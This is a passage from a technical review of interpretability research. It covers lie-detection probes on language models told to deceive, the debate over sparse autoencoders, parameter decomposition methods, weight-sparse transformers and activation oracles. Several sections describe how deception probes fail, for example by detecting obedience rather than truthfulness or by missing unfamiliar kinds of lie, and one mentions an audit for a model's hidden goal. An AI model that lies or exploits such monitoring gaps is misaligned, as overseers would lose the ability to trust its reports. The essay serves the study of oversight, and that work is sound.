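Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had judged simple statements true or false under instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. For each model, they trained small neural networks to recognise the lies, first from the text of the question and reply, then with a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words, and then with one hidden layer after another.

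With the text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 depending on the model. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data didn't make up for lack of access, since 100 examples with one hidden layer gave 0.92 and 3,000 without any gave 0.90.

This is better evidence for the value of examining a model's internals than the cyberattack results, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage of using activations, because the text-only networks received compressed word counts rather than the text as a capable language model would read it. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

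The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, such as claiming not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar problem in probes from earlier papers. They asked Llama 3.3 70B sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. Then they compared a correct answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. (The exception scored 0 on a different test.) The probes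 had apparently learned to detect obedience to instructions, which went along with honesty in their training data.

The researchers fixed the problem by training a new linear probe on better data, which combined simple facts with questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. Truth and obedience therefore conflicted in part of the training data. When Llama had to play characters such as a flat-earther, this probe separated true from false replies with an AUROC of about 0.98. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise attributes the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data, and reports a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles after training on more varied ones.

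Both results suggest that a linear direction can suffice if the labels are good enough. But von Klinski and colleagues expect more misleading patterns to be found. On another model, one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for such patterns almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 on replies in character.

### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Nanda had written that the DeepMind experiment tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and completely. Marks disagreed. He expected that even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false however good the SAE is, so he thought the result showed a limit of interpretability more generally. His argument can be set out in four steps:

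1. A linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because nobody makes use of the direction it finds.
2. Such a probe beat the SAE probes at detecting harmful intent.
3. If a method without interpretability does a task better, interpretability isn't needed for that task.
4. So tasks that need interpretability are rarer than people thought, and the whole field is less important than they thought.

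The first step is right if interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour, since a classifier on its own explains nothing. But the probe still needs the model's activations, so an auditor who could see only the model's replies couldn't use one. The probe's success may therefore count against the need to explain a model without weakening the case for access to its internals.

The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker because it generalises from the tasks researchers have tried, which mostly come with good labels, to the tasks that matter. Marks also said there had been no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. If so, it was likely to fail whether or not the field is valuable, and its failure should lower our estimate of the field only a little. His claim that a loss to an obvious baseline should almost always lower that estimate can still be true,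 even if the drop is usually small.

Nanda replied that his change of mind rested on many results, not just this one. He would have been content with SAE probes that did slightly worse than the linear probe, but thought that "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts". He allowed that harmful intent might not be a true concept in the model, or that the SAEs might just be bad. Either way, he thought their poor performance on a task people care about, where linear probes did well, counted against SAEs.

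He assumes that a good dictionary would bring a sparse probe's score close to the linear probe's. This is more modest than the prediction Marks attacked, that the sparse probe would do better, but it can still fail. Suppose an SAE has found every feature perfectly, and a request counts as harmful when the sum of 200 independent, equally important features is above its median. A linear probe can use all 200 and score 1, but a sparse probe that uses 20 of them would score only about 0.64, even though there is nothing wrong with the dictionary.

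The choice of layer can also produce a gap between linear and sparse probes. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, pointed out that at a badly chosen layer a linear probe can still combine many weakly related features, while a sparse probe can't. One of the researchers accepted this in principle but doubted that it made a big difference. The DeepMind team also probed at a single layer, the one that gave the most reliable results.

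The size of the gap is also debatable. Smith and colleagues report that probes with five or more latents largely closed it, although those probes still did distinctly worse on data from new sources. The SAEs' reconstructions had also lost relevant information, which is stronger evidence for Nanda's view.

Nanda's claim about what the SAEs found and Marks's claim about what the task required can both be right. The SAEs may have missed relevant information on a task where nobody needed to explain the model.

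### Removing a cue that no labels isolate

Marks thinks interpretability should be tested on problems that can't be solved using labels. His main example is a profession classifier that had come to rely on gender. He and his colleagues repaired it with a method called SHIFT.

Suppose every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier adds 1 to its score for signs of nursing and 1 for signs of being a woman, and subtracts 1 for signs of being a professor and 1 for signs of being a man. It predicts "nurse" if the total is positive. This classifier is perfect on the training data, but a male nurse scores +1 − 1 = 0, so its prediction for him is no better than chance. Checking its predictions against the training labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because "nurse" and "woman" always occur together in that data. A new linear probe trained on the same labels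 would have the same problem.

SHIFT gets around this in three steps:

1. Find the SAE latents that the classifier relies on.
2. Have a person interpret each latent and judge whether it concerns the profession or only gender.
3. Remove the gender latents and keep the rest of the classifier.

In the example, this removes the second part of the score, so the male nurse gets +1. The person's understanding of the latents supplies the information that the labels lacked. The method would fail if the latents had misleading descriptions, or if one latent mixed nursing with gender, so it is a fair test of whether interpretations are good enough to act on. Marks says the same of probing experiments in which people choose which latents a probe may use.

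But deleting the gendered words also worked well. It requires no access to the model's internals and no labels that separate gender from profession, only a person who knows which words reveal gender. According to the title of the post that reported this result, SHIFT itself relies on token-level features in this task. If so, the two methods removed much the same information, SHIFT from the activations and word deletion from the text.

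Marks had written that he knew of only one other technique that could work without labels that isolate the unwanted cue. That technique uses *concept bottleneck networks*, which make every decision pass through a set of named concepts, and Marks thinks it is arguably interpretability too. Word deletion is a counterexample, at least for this task. It has made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but he maintains that interpretability could solve problems of this kind that almost no other technique could.

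Whether he is right depends on cases where the cue isn't tied to particular words. His example is a model that might tell people either what it thinks is correct or what they already think is correct. If the people who label the training data are always right, the two habits produce the same answers, and there is no word to delete that would separate them. SHIFT could help in principle, but only if the SAE has separate latents for the two habits and someone can tell them apart. Problems such as absorption make that uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that promising results like SHIFT's each come from a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

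The probe that von Klinski and colleagues built partly supports the sceptic in the exchange who would rather work on better data. Honesty and obedience went together in the older training sets, and the researchers separated them by making new examples, without interpreting any latents. But they could do this because they knew the correct answers to their questions. They could not have made such examples for questions that no human can answer, where it would matter most whether a model reports what it believes or what people want to hear.

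### Three kinds of baseline

When a sparse autoencoder performs worse than a baseline, the conclusion to draw depends on what the baseline uses and whether anyone has to understand the model to use that baseline.

| Baseline | Examples | What a win over SAEs implies for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompting, deleting words, a language model that reads the text | Nobody needs to look inside the model |
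| Uses internals without explaining them | A linear probe as a classifier, a steering vector made from two prompts | Nobody needs to explain the model, though access to its internals may still help |
| Explanatory | Reading the texts on which a probe's direction is most active | Explanation may still be needed, but another method provides it better than SAEs |

If any of these methods beats SAEs, that counts against SAEs. Only a win by one of the first two counts against interpretability as a whole, and only a win by a black-box method also counts against examining a model's internals. To show that the internals contributed something, a probe must also beat a good black-box method, or match it with less compute. The Gemini probes did the latter.

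The same tool can fall in different rows depending on how people use it. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets by examining the text on which an ordinary probe was most active. Marks calls this arguably an interpretability technique and says the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to other interpretability methods. In an audit where researchers looked for a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. That search doesn't use the model's internals, so Marks takes its success almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is less needed.

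A baseline's win carries over only to tasks that provide the data it needs. The probe for harmful intent had thousands of labelled examples, and the new examples it was tested on showed the same kind of intent. Someone checking a model for forms of deception nobody has seen before has no such examples. The lie detectors of Goyal and colleagues were nearly perfect on familiar lies but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

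## Parameter decomposition as a replacement

SAEs were meant to produce a list of a model's parts without the labels that probes need. Parameter decomposition is meant to produce such a list from the model's weights instead of its activations. If it works, SAEs were the wrong method within a sound research programme. But if it rests on the same assumptions as SAEs, their failure is a reason to doubt it too.

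### Patterns the model may not use

One argument for decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations is that activations reflect the text as well as the model. Methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation may therefore find features that help describe those activations but miss the features that the model's later layers use.

Suppose a model represents objects that are either blue or red and either squares or circles, and that its later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's features are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", and every object activates two of them. An SAE could learn these four features, but the sparsity penalty favours learning "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" instead, because then only one latent is active at a time. The SAE would reconstruct the activations perfectly and every label would be accurate, even though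 the model has no feature for any of these combinations.

Sparsity can also favour the opposite answer. If five colours and five shapes were active at once and every pairing had its own latent, 25 latents would be active instead of 10, so an SAE would be sparser if it learned colours and shapes separately. But the model might still be using the combinations, because some later layer needs them. The activations of one layer aren't enough to determine which description the rest of the model uses.

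Deleting a latent and seeing the output change doesn't show that the model uses that latent as a unit. Deleting "red square" would change the output for red squares even if the model divides things up differently. A better defence of the latent is that this mismatch may not matter, because someone who learns that a model represents red squares has still learned something true. But this defence would also cover individual neurons, which contain all the same information in a form that people mostly can't read. A decomposition is supposed to find the form in which the model's computations become simple.

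Proponents of the argument accept that it isn't conclusive. Their examples show how a method could go wrong, but not how often it does in a language model. The argument also applies only partly to transcoders and crosscoders, because they use information from more than one place in the model, although the standard versions could still learn "red square".

A classifier that separates A from B could have identical weights whether A and B are harmless or dangerous, so nobody can judge its safety from its weights without knowing what its inputs stand for. Parameter decomposition largely avoids this problem because it splits the weights according to which inputs the model needs them for.

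### Three demands on the parts

The method writes the complete set of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Each component is itself a full set of weights, though most of its entries may be zero. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, make three demands on the components:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
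- *Minimality*: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

A decomposition can easily meet some of these demands by neglecting another. Treating the whole network as one component is perfectly faithful and requires only one component per input, but we learn nothing from it. Splitting the weights into individual numbers makes each component very simple, but each input then needs a huge number of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call a set of components the network's mechanisms if it meets all three demands well.

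The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025 and was hard to use. It stored every component as a full set of weights, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory of the network. Users had to guess in advance how many components each input would need. APD also chose those components using gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes and are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

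### How stochastic parameter decomposition works

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, goes about it differently.

It splits each weight matrix W into *subcomponents* of the simplest possible kind, which mathematicians call rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads an activation a along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u, so it contributes (v·a)u to the layer's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A mechanism that needs several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, has to be assembled from them afterwards.

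For every subcomponent, a small trained network predicts a *causal importance* g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent in full, and 0 means removing it, wholly or partly, would not change the output.

SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The masked network should still give the same output as the original.

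Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be an easier test, but it can miss mistakes. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to some output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so they would look unimportant even though the output depends on each of them. Masks of 0.9 and 0.2 would shift the output by 0.7 and reveal the mistake.

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

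L = L_faith + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ|g|ᵖ

L_faith is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_all measures how much the output changes when SPD masks every layer at once, and L_layer does the same for one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term penalises importance. Without it, the network that predicts importance could avoid all errors by rating every subcomponent as important.

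The penalty here applies to a prediction about the subcomponents, so it doesn't push their weights towards zero. An ordinary SAE penalizes the size of its latents, which causes shrinkage.

### A toy model taken apart

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, makes a good test because people know how it works. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

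where x lists the strengths of the five features, and W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature.

Suppose only the third feature is active, at strength 0.8. Then Wx is 0.8 times the third column, because x multiplies the other four columns by zero. When Wᵀ expands the two numbers back into five, the other columns produce only interference, which b and the ReLU mostly remove. The network would give nearly the same output without those four columns. So each column is a separate mechanism, and the correct decomposition consists of five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

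Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with 20 subcomponents. After training, five contained one column each and the other 15 had shrunk to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000, and the average length was 99.3% of the true length, compared with about 90% for APD.

An SAE might have found the same five directions. The methods differ more clearly on a version of the model with an extra identity matrix between the two steps, which passes the activation on unchanged. All five features go through this matrix, so a transcoder trained on it could learn five latents, or many more if its dictionary were larger, each for a narrower range of inputs. But the matrix does the same thing to every input. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the fewest that can add up to a two-dimensional identity matrix, and found seven in the whole network, while APD failed on this model.

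The answer is less certain in a harder toy model, where 50 neurons learned to compute 100 simple functions. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that act together as one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct and attribute APD's to a badly chosen setting.

But SPD also gives roughly one part per function if β₃ is too high. The researchers can tell when this happens, because the masked network no longer reproduces the original output well. Still, they were unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence for the method than the pentagon. In deeper versions of the same model, the results also varied with the random starting weights.

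### From toy models to a language model

Other researchers then used SPD to find the parts of a small transformer that continue repeated sequences, and applied it to a single layer of GPT-2. Neither application decomposed a whole language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text.

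The test first had to become stricter, because random masks rarely include the most damaging combination. Decompositions trained only with random masks could fail badly when an optimiser searched for the worst masks. The new version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), runs such a search during training, and the subcomponents have to withstand the masks it finds.

Without this strictness, a lookup table could pass as a good decomposition. Suppose someone created one component for each training text that produced the right output on that text by itself, then added a remainder so that everything summed to the original weights. Each text would need only one component. The decomposition would look faithful and minimal but reveal nothing about how the network works. The masks rule it out, because switching on some of the components made for other texts would ruin the output.

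VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. If a subcomponent is fully important on s of the tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). For a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs on 250 tokens each, this gives about 4,484. Two subcomponents with one job each would give about 3,986 in total, so the penalty favours splitting the jobs. This doesn't always work. One subcomponent that responded to female names and words about women was also active in some scientific texts.

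The decomposition covered all the weight matrices except those that convert tokens into activations and back. It had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were live, and the model needed about 205 of them per token on average. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text when they kept all or some of the subcomponents. The right-hand column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

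| What they kept | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents that VPD marks as important therefore account for much of the model's behaviour, but what they leave out took most of the training to learn. The residual error of SAEs poses the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave performance equivalent to 10% of the training compute, whereas they decomposed an entire model. But GPT-4 is much more capable than the model they decomposed, so the comparison doesn't show that VPD would do better on GPT-4.

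The results are worse when the masks are deliberately chosen to damage the model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original's (0 means no change). The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. A model that assigned every token equal probability would score at most about 11. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely damages the model's predictions.

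Some failure under this test is acceptable, because noise from parts the model doesn't use can add up. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add noise of size 0.01 to an output, half of them positive and half negative, so that they cancel. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of 50. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same masks on many texts at once when they evaluate a decomposition, because a real flaw should do damage on all of the texts. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, so the most important test of the method has no set threshold for passing.

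### Comparison with dictionary methods

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. They replaced all four layers at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given number of active parts, VPD worsened the predictions less than ordinary transcoders did, and less than cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers.

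This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained only to reproduce the output of each layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. In one setting, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the prediction loss by 0.23, while VPD raised it by 0.42.

But these transcoders worked well only when each received the original model's activations, as it had in training. When each received the activations produced by the earlier replacements, errors included, the loss rose by roughly 3. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD's steadier result is more reassuring for someone who wants to know how the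 model works and not just to replace it.

VPD's parts were no easier to understand, however. The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had it pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can have accurate labels, so even a high score on this test would be weak evidence that a part reflects something the decomposed model learned.

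VPD succeeds more clearly on attention layers. These layers move information between tokens using several parallel units called heads, and dictionary methods have had trouble with computations spread over more than one head. In one attention layer, VPD found a subcomponent that was important on 97% of tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended to them strongly. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only a fragment of this mechanism.

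VPD also seems to avoid splitting features ever more finely as it is given more subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed live in every case. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, however many they had.

Even when the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves can differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with different random starting weights and matched each part to the most similar one in another run. For VPD, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write along, 0.52 for those they read along, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The closest equivalent in transcoders is their output directions, which scored 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones when trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the final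 output scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. VPD, the proposed replacement, was therefore less consistent than standard transcoders, and inconsistency between runs was one of the faults that did most to discredit SAEs.

### Explaining one word

Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible. When they required only that the chosen subcomponents produce the right answer by themselves, six were enough, and these raised the probability to 0.90. The six also had a simple interpretation, in which four carried the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detected a verb that a pronoun was likely to follow.

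The explanation based on six subcomponents was badly incomplete. When a search chose how much of the remaining subcomponents to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six could produce the word, but they couldn't counteract other parts of the model that promote different words. An explanation that largely survived this test needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.44. Because the search used only one sentence, it may have exploited some chance interference, so a few of the 150 may matter less than this suggests.

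The result is awkward for interpretability beyond VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier work on circuits, which are groups of parts that together produce some behaviour, has the same flaw, because it tested small sets of parts without such a search. VPD deserves credit for exposing an attractive explanation as inadequate, which common SAE scores often fail to do. But the more accurate explanation has 150 parts for one pronoun in a very small model, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of them. They traced the strongest connections by hand, and those connections show only how strongly one part influenced another on this sentence, not the rule it followed.

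Ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network completely or nearly so, is therefore a long way off. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single texts into explanations of whole kinds of behaviour, and they want to automate the work. They don't yet know whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined this way.

### An edit and its price

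If the parts are real, people should be able to change a model's behavior by editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was important at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and redirected its output to make the model write a surprised face, ":o", instead. This worked, with some side effects on other text.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, the low-compute form of finetuning that also beat SAEs at steering. LoRA trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on nearby text but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both. The comparison fairly strongly favoured the edit in one way, since the researchers had picked a task for which the model had several dedicated subcomponents. But VPD also gave LoRA some help, because LoRA's training examples came from places where VPD had marked the subcomponent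 as important. The researchers still see promise in VPD when labelled examples are hard to get, and Marks makes the same argument for SAEs.

The decomposition takes a lot of compute for such a small model. The network that predicts importances has roughly 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Training used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder, and every step included a search for damaging masks. Researchers have trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, which is over 130 times as large as the model that VPD decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only for a narrow range of text might take much less compute. That could help with a known problem, but it would not produce a complete list.

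### How much it shares with sparse autoencoders

Parameter decomposition drops the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, which helps with features that aren't single directions. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, for example, a parameter component made of two subcomponents could handle the whole plane containing the circle. But Bushnaq and colleagues mostly studied subcomponents one at a time, and each subcomponent still reads along one direction and writes along another.

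Parameter decomposition still assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they take this for granted, since a network without separable parts couldn't be decomposed at all. The method also assumes that people can understand the parts. And it still rewards sparsity, though now in the use of weights, so it may share faults that sparsity causes in sparse autoencoders.

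Absorption is a likely candidate. In the earlier example, the token "short" contained two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. Call them s, for "starts with S", and t, for the word itself. Suppose a matrix responds to s by writing p and to t by writing q. There are two ways to split it:

W = psᵀ + qtᵀ

W = p(s − t)ᵀ + (p + q)tᵀ

Both sums give the same matrix. On "short", the natural version needs both parts, while the other needs only one because p(s − t)ᵀ contributes (1 − 1)p = 0. On other words that start with S, each version needs one part. Minimality therefore favours the version with absorption, and no choice of masks would reveal the absorption, because switching p(s − t)ᵀ on or off doesn't change the output on "short". The cancellation is exact only if s and t are equally strong whenever they occur together, so this kind of absorption may be rarer in real models than the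 example suggests.

A sceptic could say that parameter decomposition repeats the SAE approach with parameters in place of activations. Like SAEs, which also looked good at this stage, it learns a large dictionary and a sparse code, starts from toy models with known answers, and uses a language model to label the results.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project that Sharkey managed, contains the best reply to this. A transcoder replaces part of the model with a different and usually much wider network, which may compute things that the original couldn't. Researchers must therefore guess the form of the model's computations before they start. Parameter components always add up to the original weights, and any subset of them gives weights that the same architecture could have. The method so has less freedom to invent structure, which would explain why it doesn't keep splitting features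 as its capacity grows.

The reply is partly right, but parameter decomposition still leaves some freedom. A separate network, larger than the model itself, determines which parts matter on each input, and different runs can still arrive at different parts despite the constraint on the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set of mechanisms, and that many decompositions could be equally faithful to the model. Disagreement between runs would then not be a flaw, but this possibility also weakens the red-squares argument, which assumed that the model has features of its own for a method to miss. Some decompositions could still be wrong even if several are right. Telling them apart would then depend on the search for damaging masks, and nobody has yet said how much damage is acceptable for a correct decomposition.

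## Models trained to be readable and models trained to describe activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and parameter decomposition look for the parts of a network that has already been trained. Some researchers instead build networks whose parts are easy to find. Others train a second model to describe a network's activations in words. Both alternatives could continue if everyone gave up on SAEs, though each has some connection with them.

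### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing how many they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

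In an ordinary model, a neuron can read from every number in an activation, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of numbers. When each neuron has only a few connections, keeping a concept in one place uses fewer of them. An SAE relies on the assumption that the model is sparse in some way, and its description is wrong if that assumption is wrong. Researchers who train the model itself to be sparse don't need to make that assumption, but the model gets worse at predicting text.

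Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. But widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its capability and its interpretability.

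### Isolating a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. They froze every other node at its average activation (*mean ablation*).

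The averages were taken over all the training text, which is stricter than averaging over the task's own prompts. If every prompt contains a quotation mark, an average over those prompts still carries that information, and the circuit gets it without having to compute it.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

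The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

The researchers could also test their explanation of another circuit, which detects nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a flat list with one bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 40 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The real model did fail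 on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it treat a flat list as nested, as the explanation predicted. These results are better evidence than an accurate label because the explanation predicted how the model would go wrong.

The researchers interpreted only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day. They also knew what task they were explaining. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation doesn't use most of them, so this circuit would be hard to find without knowing what to look for. And mean ablation is a fairly mild test. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part explanation of "The princess lost her" also worked until they searched for damaging combinations of the other parts, and nobody knows how the sparse circuits would do in such a search.

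Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares these circuits with a well-known one from 2022 for indirect object identification. This is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLP layers unexplained. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges the comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model while his team trained a new one to be easy to explain.

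He also says neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### From the readable model to the one in use

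Developers need to check the models they deploy, and those have dense weights. The sparse model shows one way to close a string correctly. A dense model may do it differently, or do it the same way but with the steps still too mixed up with its other computations for anyone to read.

Some evidence suggests that models trained to be readable work like ordinary models. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, and mostly the same tokens are hard for both to predict. But models can fail on the same inputs for different reasons.

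Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with a *bridge* at each step to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

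These are two preliminary cases, and a successful edit doesn't show that the models compute their answers in the same way. A steering vector made from two contrasting prompts might have worked as well. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The bridge has to meet a stricter requirement than an ordinary SAE, because a working model must compute with those latents. Still, the only tested way to connect the readable models to existing ones uses something close to an SAE.

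Even without SAEs, weight-sparse models would still show that a network can predict code while containing circuits that people understand down to single weights. That refutes the claim that neural networks are inherently unreadable, but it leaves open whether anyone can read the large models in use today. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, which would limit ambitious interpretability whatever the method.

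### Steinhardt's case for trained assistants

A trained model might be able to read activations even if people can't. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system in which an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts the text that comes next from that list alone. The developers then finetune the system to answer questions about the model.

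The list of concepts is sparse, as in an SAE, but it is trained to predict text rather than reconstruct activations. Representing a high-variance direction therefore doesn't help in training if the direction has no effect on the text. As with SAE features, concepts can become permanently inactive. Without an extra training term to prevent this, the concepts' coverage and label quality stopped improving or declined.

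Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which accompanied the paper, argues for training such assistants in general. He has three steps in mind:

1. Choose a task that an AI assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes them.
2. Train the assistant on a great deal of data.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, for example by forcing its answers through a short list of concepts.

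In his view, interpretability would then improve with more compute and data, as AI systems have in other areas. The assistant would have an incentive to understand the whole model, and people would judge it by whether its answers are right. He also claims less for sparse features than most SAE researchers did, valuing them because people can inspect them and not because they solve superposition. Something with more structure, such as a logical formula, might work better.

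If Steinhardt is right, many of the results against SAEs matter less. It matters little that two training runs produce different lists of concepts if both lists support correct answers. But the argument depends on the task in the first step, and predicting the next words may be too easy. The text alone is often enough to predict them, so an assistant could do well by recovering the text from the activations while learning little about the model. Predicting the effects of an intervention would be a better test, because the text doesn't determine them. Steinhardt also expects the assistant to reach a complete understanding in the limit, but this is so far only a presumption. Even if it did, people would receive only the part of that understanding that fits through the bottleneck.

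### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model finetuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training it requires questions with known answers, which researchers can create by telling a model to behave in a certain way, recording its activations later in the conversation, and asking the oracle about the behaviour.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles improved consistently as the training tasks became more varied. In their main illustration, a model has learned to make users guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle reveals both the word and the aim of the game.

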